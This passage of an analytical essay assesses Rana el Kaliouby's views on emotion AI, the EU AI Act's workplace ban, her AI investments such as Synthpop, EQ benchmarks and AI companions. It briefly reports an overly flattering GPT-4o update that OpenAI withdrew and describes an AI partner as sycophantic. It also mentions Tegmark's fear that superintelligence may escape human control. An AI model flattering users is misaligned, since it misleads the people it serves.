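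Ito's other objection was that her refusals may achieve little. Once people know that something can be done, he said, somebody else has a business opportunity in doing what Affectiva won't. He compared this to the scientists who had misgivings about the atom bomb but could not uninvent it. El Kaliouby conceded the point: "Joi's right." She said she could set clear licence terms and speak publicly about good and bad uses. SCL, the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, may be an example of what Ito feared. According to MIT Technology Review, it has reportedly used facial analysis to assess whether voters really felt what they said about candidates. Affectiva had by then published evidence that faces carry some information about political preference.

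Refusing a bad customer denies them the best available product for a while and shows other founders that a company can survive saying no, but one company's refusal can't replace a law.

El Kaliouby also argues that "any technology in human history is neutral" and that what matters is how people decide to use it. One of her favourite ideas in 2015 was a refrigerator that locks up the ice cream when its owner is stressed. On Should This Exist?, the host imagined one that offers more instead. Both could use the same software, which supports el Kaliouby's point.

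The objection is that the people who build a technology make many of the important decisions before any user does. The Institute of Network Cultures essay argues, for example, that developers chose a model of emotion that was easy to measure and sell. A technology can also make some uses much easier than others. Software that reads faces through an ordinary camera is well suited to watching people without their knowledge. El Kaliouby's conduct fits this view better than her slogan does, since she ruled out whole markets instead of leaving the decision to each customer.

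### Enforcing a licence

Customers uploaded videos to Affectiva's cloud service, so the company could have looked for violations of the rule by asking for consent forms and checking samples. It also sold a developer kit that let programmers build the software into their own apps. If an app analyses faces on a phone and sends nothing back, the seller cannot see who is in front of the camera.

A seller could demand audits, require an on-screen notice that developers can't remove, or issue expiring licence keys and refuse to renew them for customers who break the terms. These measures cost money and annoy customers. The people whose faces the software analysed have the most reason to complain, but they didn't sign the contract and may not know it exists. A new owner can also change the terms, and Smart Eye now controls Affectiva's licences.

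### The European ban

El Kaliouby has long said that companies' own principles are not enough. She called for "thoughtful regulation" in 2020 and again in 2022. In 2019 she thought countries could agree on sensors that keep drivers safe, which China was promoting. She doubted that they would agree more broadly, because China did not share her company's values on data.

The European Union has since gone further than her rule in two settings. Since 2 February 2025 its AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in "the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying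 and delaying parts of the Act, but it did not propose changing this ban, which was still in force in late 2026.

The exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. Under the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, recruitment counts as part of the workplace, and a system for detecting burnout or depression among staff does not qualify for either exception. Zijderveld had given Nilsson that example as a valid use of Affectiva's technology, although she added that "mood tracking is scary".

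The ban mostly does not cover driver monitoring. The Act's preamble classes fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so an employer may use a camera that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep. Software that infers the driver's anger would have to qualify for the safety exception. The preamble also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

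| Use | El Kaliouby's position | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring staff stress | Acceptable with consent | Banned |
| Ranking applicants by expression | Acceptable with consent | Banned |
| Reading pupils' boredom in class | Acceptable with consent | Banned |
| Testing advertisements on volunteers | Acceptable with consent | Allowed, but people must be told |
| Lie detection by police | Refused | Allowed in principle, with high-risk safeguards |

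The Act forbids uses that she would leave to the people concerned, but it also permits a use that she refuses, as the last row shows.

The difference arises because el Kaliouby treats an employee's informed consent as sufficient, while the Act makes no exception for consent. The Act's preamble cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, along with doubts about the science, and an employee's signature removes neither. The drawback is that a call-centre worker who wants software to coach her on how she sounds to customers can't get it from her employer if it works by inferring her emotions. El Kaliouby's rule would allow it, but would also allow the same software in an office where everyone signed because the manager was watching.

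## Human-centric AI and her optimism

Since selling Affectiva, el Kaliouby has tried to influence AI by choosing which companies to fund and whom to interview. She calls the kind she backs "human-centric AI". Deque, which hosted her as a keynote speaker in February 2026, gives her usual definition as AI that is good for people, good for the planet and ethical. In her 2026 interview with Sinan Aral for Pioneers of AI, she said it "unlocks human potential, not necessarily replaces human abilities", but called this debatable because AI will automate some jobs.

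The two parts of the definition can conflict. Software that replaces a hospital's clerks might still be good for people overall if patients see a doctor sooner. Software that helps a scammer write to ten times as many victims extends the scammer's abilities but is bad for almost everyone else. So it matters which part she applies when she invests.

### The funds and the podcast

In 2022 el Kaliouby co-founded the AI Operators Fund, which invested in 40 companies. She then started Blue Tulip Ventures with Gabi Zijderveld, Affectiva's former chief marketing officer. *Blue Tulip Ventures*, an entry in Superscout's investor directory, dates the firm to 2024 and lists a goal of backing about 30 start-ups. The firm had made four investments when she spoke at South by Southwest in 2026. She also invests her own money and is a venture partner at BOLD Capital Partners.

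Blue Tulip looks for companies in health, work and sustainable living. It asks founders a set of ethics questions, and el Kaliouby told Masters of Scale that it turns down those who have "not at all thought about it" or are not open to it. She wants everyone to ask AI companies how they deal with bias, privacy and security, and where their product should not be used.

This standard is easy to meet, since a founder with a harmful product can have thoughtful answers. Affectiva's refusal of surveillance work was stricter because it ruled out a whole market. When Aral asked el Kaliouby what she looks for in a founder, she named conviction, technical depth, knowledge of the field, closeness to sales and a product that rivals can't easily copy. She didn't name ethics, though earlier in the interview she had said she tries to pick companies that are "almost self-regulating" about manipulation.

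When Masters of Scale's podcast *Pioneers of AI* began in 2024, el Kaliouby promised a balanced view of AI, including where it can go wrong. Guests have included critics such as Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, as well as the heads of Synthpop, Tough Day and Goodword, three companies in which she has invested. She disclosed her stake in Synthpop on air.

### Synthpop and the line between extending and replacing

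Synthpop sells software that handles paperwork and phone calls for medical offices. Its chief executive, Elad Ferber, explained the business to el Kaliouby in Masters of Scale's *Elad Ferber wants AI agents to answer the call* (2024). A large clinic may employ dozens of people to call insurers, and they can spend 45 minutes on hold to learn whether a plan covers a treatment. Synthpop's agent makes the call in a clone of Ferber's voice, works through the phone menu and looks up what it needs in the clinic's records. If a case is too complicated, it brings in a person.

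Synthpop charges for each successful call, which Ferber defines as one where "a human would not need to do that". So the company earns money when it replaces part of someone's work. When it announced a $15 million funding round, Synthpop said its system automates up to 80% of healthcare business processes at a fifth of the cost of human labour.

El Kaliouby openly told Aral that Synthpop aims to automate the whole series of tasks a health administrator does, and that organisations might then need fewer administrators. Those who remain might supervise a team of AI agents.

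Suppose a clinic has 30 administrators and the software takes over 80% of their work. This is generous to Synthpop, because 80% of processes need not be 80% of the hours. The remaining work would fill six jobs, and the clinic would need five times as many patients to keep all 30 people busy. Ferber says his customers struggle to fill these posts and that turnover is high, so a clinic could shrink its team without dismissing anyone, but it would still have fewer jobs.

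Synthpop may well be good for people overall, since it saves clinics money and could get patients treated sooner. But it replaces the clerks' work instead of extending what they can do. El Kaliouby's best defence is her view that machines should take on tasks people don't want to do, and waiting on hold is one of them. But clerks who dislike the task may still need the wage. Ferber expects the effect to fall on entry-level staff, while people with five or ten years' experience stay valuable. If so, it is unclear where the next generation of experienced staff will come from. El Kaliouby has faced a version of this problem herself. After Blue Tulip started using an AI "chief of staff", she wondered what to do with its junior people.

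Her broader investment case also relies on AI replacing workers. In Masters of Scale's *AI in 2026*, she said that instead of selling a law firm a tool that makes its lawyers more efficient, "you just sell an AI lawyer". This means disrupting the labour market as well as the software industry, a prospect she called a "multi-trillion dollar opportunity" and "very exciting".

| Company she has invested in | What it sells | Extends or replaces? |
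|---|---|---|
| Synthpop | Automated health administration | Mostly replaces |
| Tough Day | AI managers | Replaces some of a manager's work |
| Goodword | Help with keeping up personal contacts | Extends |
| Via AI | Introductions for salespeople | Extends |

So el Kaliouby prefers AI that extends people, but she doesn't treat this as a condition for investing.

She expects some jobs to disappear. But she reported that companies at a Fortune conference said they were hiring more entry-level staff, for different work. She also repeated the saying that you will lose your job to somebody who knows how to use AI, not to AI itself. That may be true in marketing or design, but it doesn't fit Synthpop's calls, where the customer pays only if no human has to do the work.

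### EQ and what developers measure

At South by Southwest, el Kaliouby argued that AI needs emotional and social intelligence to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities. She said developers neglect these because "we only build what we measure for" and all of today's benchmarks are "IQ focused". She asked for benchmarks that measure EQ.

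Whether AGI needs EQ depends largely on how AGI is defined. If it must do everything people can do, it has to understand people, but if it only has to do research or write software, it might need much less EQ. Aral gave her some evidence that social skill is useful even when no people are involved. In a competition at MIT, AI agents negotiated with one another, and warmth was one of the best predictors of success. Warm agents got less out of each deal but reached more deals, so they did better overall.

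Her claim about benchmarks is wrong as stated. In 2023 Samuel Paech published EQ-Bench, in which a language model reads a dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels various emotions. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five emotional-intelligence tests designed for people, with questions about what someone in a given situation is likely to feel or should do. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

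These tests use only text, so a model can do well on them without detecting a shaky voice, and a more limited version of her complaint is fair. But Paech also found that models' scores on EQ-Bench correlated at 0.97 with their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with el Kaliouby's view that AI's IQ is advancing much faster than its EQ. A more useful test would follow people who talk to a model for weeks and check whether they end up better off.

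If developers build what they measure, a bad EQ benchmark could also do harm. People tend to feel understood when someone agrees with them, so a test that rewards this feeling would reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model and said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

El Kaliouby also told Aral that most AI is "completely oblivious" to nonverbal signals and learns that you are sad only if you say so in words. This is true of typed conversations, but when OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, the model commented on a presenter's heavy breathing and described his colleague's mood from a selfie. El Kaliouby herself said at South by Southwest that models now take in images, video and voice. The main gaps are routine use of these signals and evidence that models interpret them correctly. There is also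 some value in an assistant that knows only what you choose to tell it. By her own rule on consent, an assistant should not watch for stress unless the user has asked it to.

### Companions and Esther Perel's objection

El Kaliouby thinks AI can help someone who is awake and ruminating at two in the morning, but she feels "very strongly" that it should not replace a human therapist or friend. She told Aral that she loves the idea of an AI "thought partner" but is very uncomfortable with a companion that replaces a partner or friend. Still, she thinks loneliness is a real problem and that something patient and always available has value for lonely people.

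She wants human oversight of AI used for therapy, and safety tests for every model before release. Testing is easier, because a developer can simulate conversations with a suicidal or deluded user and check the replies. Oversight is harder because the software's main attraction is that it is available when no human is, such as at two in the morning. She hasn't said whether she wants someone to read the conversations later, which would reduce privacy, or the software to pass emergencies to a crisis line.

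She has also suggested that after two hours a chatbot should tell the user to talk to a real person, though she said companies have no incentive to do this because they maximise the time users spend with the product. A law can supply that incentive, as in California, which since January 2026 has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours.

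The AI with more EQ that she wants would make this problem worse, because the more empathetic a machine is, the more easily it can take a friend's place. She recognized this difficulty years ago, while she was still at Smart Eye. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Rana el Kaliouby*, she described a machine that is "amazing at empathy" and never gets bored, and said, "I don't know how I feel about that."

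The couples therapist Esther Perel put a related objection to el Kaliouby on Should This Exist? in 2019, though about software that reads emotions in messages rather than AI companions. She asked why anyone would use it instead of walking five metres to talk to a neighbour. She argued that people avoid the friction of dealing with one another, become less comfortable with it, and then need technology to relieve the discomfort. In her view, they need to re-engage with people and put up with the awkwardness, which will then lessen.

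El Kaliouby agreed that people no longer practise eye contact or facing conflict and so don't get better at them. But then she proposed another use for the software, as an "objective" third party in couples' arguments. It could tell someone, "You were really yelling", or point out that they were only half listening.

This reply starts from Perel's diagnosis but leaves her objection unanswered. A couple who let an app decide who was being condescending are avoiding the conversation Perel wants them to have. The app might still help if it worked like a coach and they needed it less over time. Researchers could test this by taking it away after a few months and seeing how the couple argue. But measuring loudness can show only that someone shouted, not whether they were disrespectful, since that requires an inference about what they meant.

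Perel has since applied a similar criticism to AI companions. Elezea's *In the Age of AI, Esther Perel’s Relationship Counseling Is More Necessary* (2026) quotes a *Vanity Fair* profile about Perel's podcast session with a man and his AI partner, Astrid. She didn't question his feelings, but called the relationship "sycophantic" and "undemanding" because Astrid has no life or history to bring to it. Neither woman dismisses people who turn to a machine. But Perel's objection goes further, because human oversight and safety tests would not make Astrid more demanding.

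### What she fears and what she doesn't

When Aral asked what scares her most about AI, el Kaliouby named its effect on the fabric of society, especially on relationships and mental health. She is most excited that AI could make people "better versions of ourselves", for example healthier or more connected. She is "more hopeful than worried, because I feel like I have agency". She has that agency through her podcast and investments, and she thinks everyone has some.

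She also worries that AI is becoming a boys' club. She noticed that the photographs with TechCrunch's funding news showed only men, day after day. She argues that AI will widen the wealth gap between men and women if women don't found AI companies or invest in them. Three of the first four companies Blue Tulip invested in have women as chief executives, although she says she has to back winning companies and doesn't invest only in women.

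She also argues that male teams build worse products. Her example is a humanoid robot that folds laundry but is too scary for her to want at home. She contrasts it with a warmer one from Grace Brown's company, Andromeda. One frightening robot is weak evidence, and she only wondered whether a diverse team had made it. Her argument about wealth is stronger because it doesn't depend on women designing different robots.

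At South by Southwest, el Kaliouby rejected the idea that robots will take over "in the sci-fi movie" way, though she expects them to take many repetitive or dangerous jobs, such as welding ships. The host played a clip of Arianna Huffington saying that humans will never be more intelligent than AI and should aim to be wiser. El Kaliouby agreed, saying "It's okay." She thinks that machines being smarter than people is a reason to value intuition and other things that AI lacks.

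Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who chairs the Future of Life Institute, worries instead about whether people could control such a machine at all. El Kaliouby interviewed him and the MIT biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt in Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*, recorded at a 2026 symposium. Tegmark said companies are closer to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than to knowing how to control it. He wants independent testing before release, and complained that a sandwich shop faces more regulation than an AI company. Esvelt fears that AI will help people make dangerous discoveries in biology, and wants humans and AI to look for such threats in advance.

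El Kaliouby mostly asked questions. She said she loved the sandwich comparison. One of Tegmark's proposals was to test models before release and leave dangerous knowledge out of most of them, which she called "a very smart MIT idea". In her closing remarks she called for collaboration across disciplines and said that both men, like her, believe people can flourish with AI. She didn't say whether she shared their fears or whether governments should require the tests.

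In her main 2026 interviews, el Kaliouby takes no position on pausing AI development or on a law against superintelligence, though she has called for guardrails, transparency and safety tests elsewhere. Some of her guests have stronger views. When her podcast started, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman told her that he argues "very strongly" against a focus on existential risk because he sees bad people using AI as the main danger. She concluded that developers should think ahead about what could go wrong without letting it stop innovation. In October 2026, according to Pioneers of AI (2026), she discussed with the journalist Kevin Roose whether AGI has already arrived, and asked OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux why he was proud that the company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

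### Voting with your feet

El Kaliouby's hope rests on the choices that customers and investors make. Customers "get to vote with our feet" about which company receives their $20 a month, she said at South by Southwest, and investors can refuse to fund careless founders. Customer choice can work when the customer is the one who would be harmed and can foresee the harm. A parent who learns that a chatbot encourages children to talk all night can cancel the subscription.

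Even then, leaving may be hard. After a login problem, OpenAI told her she would have to start again with a new account. She "totally freaked out" at the thought of losing three years of conversations, and OpenAI eventually fixed the problem. She concluded that an assistant's memory of its user will be the new "moat", the advantage that keeps customers from switching to a rival. She looks for moats when she invests, but a moat that protects her investment also makes it harder for customers to leave.

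Consumer choice does less to protect people who are not customers. A clerk whose job Synthpop automates doesn't choose the clinic's software, and the victims of an engineered virus would have had no say in which model helped design it. Loss of control is even harder to prevent through consumer choice, because a reckless developer that most customers avoid may still have enough money to build a system nobody can control. Refusing to invest may not stop the developer either, since another fund can step in. These risks need rules, such as the independent testing Tegmark proposed to her, that also bind companies she would never fund and customers who don't care.

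El Kaliouby also has a financial interest in AI's growth, since she owns shares in AI start-ups and raises money to buy more. She tells audiences to "lean in" to AI and says talk of an AI bubble is "mostly fiction". She knows these companies well and is open about being an investor, but her reassurances about jobs and the bubble need support from people with less at stake. Even her warning about AI companions is consistent with her investments, because Goodword and Via AI sell the alternative she recommends, AI that helps people stay in touch with other people.
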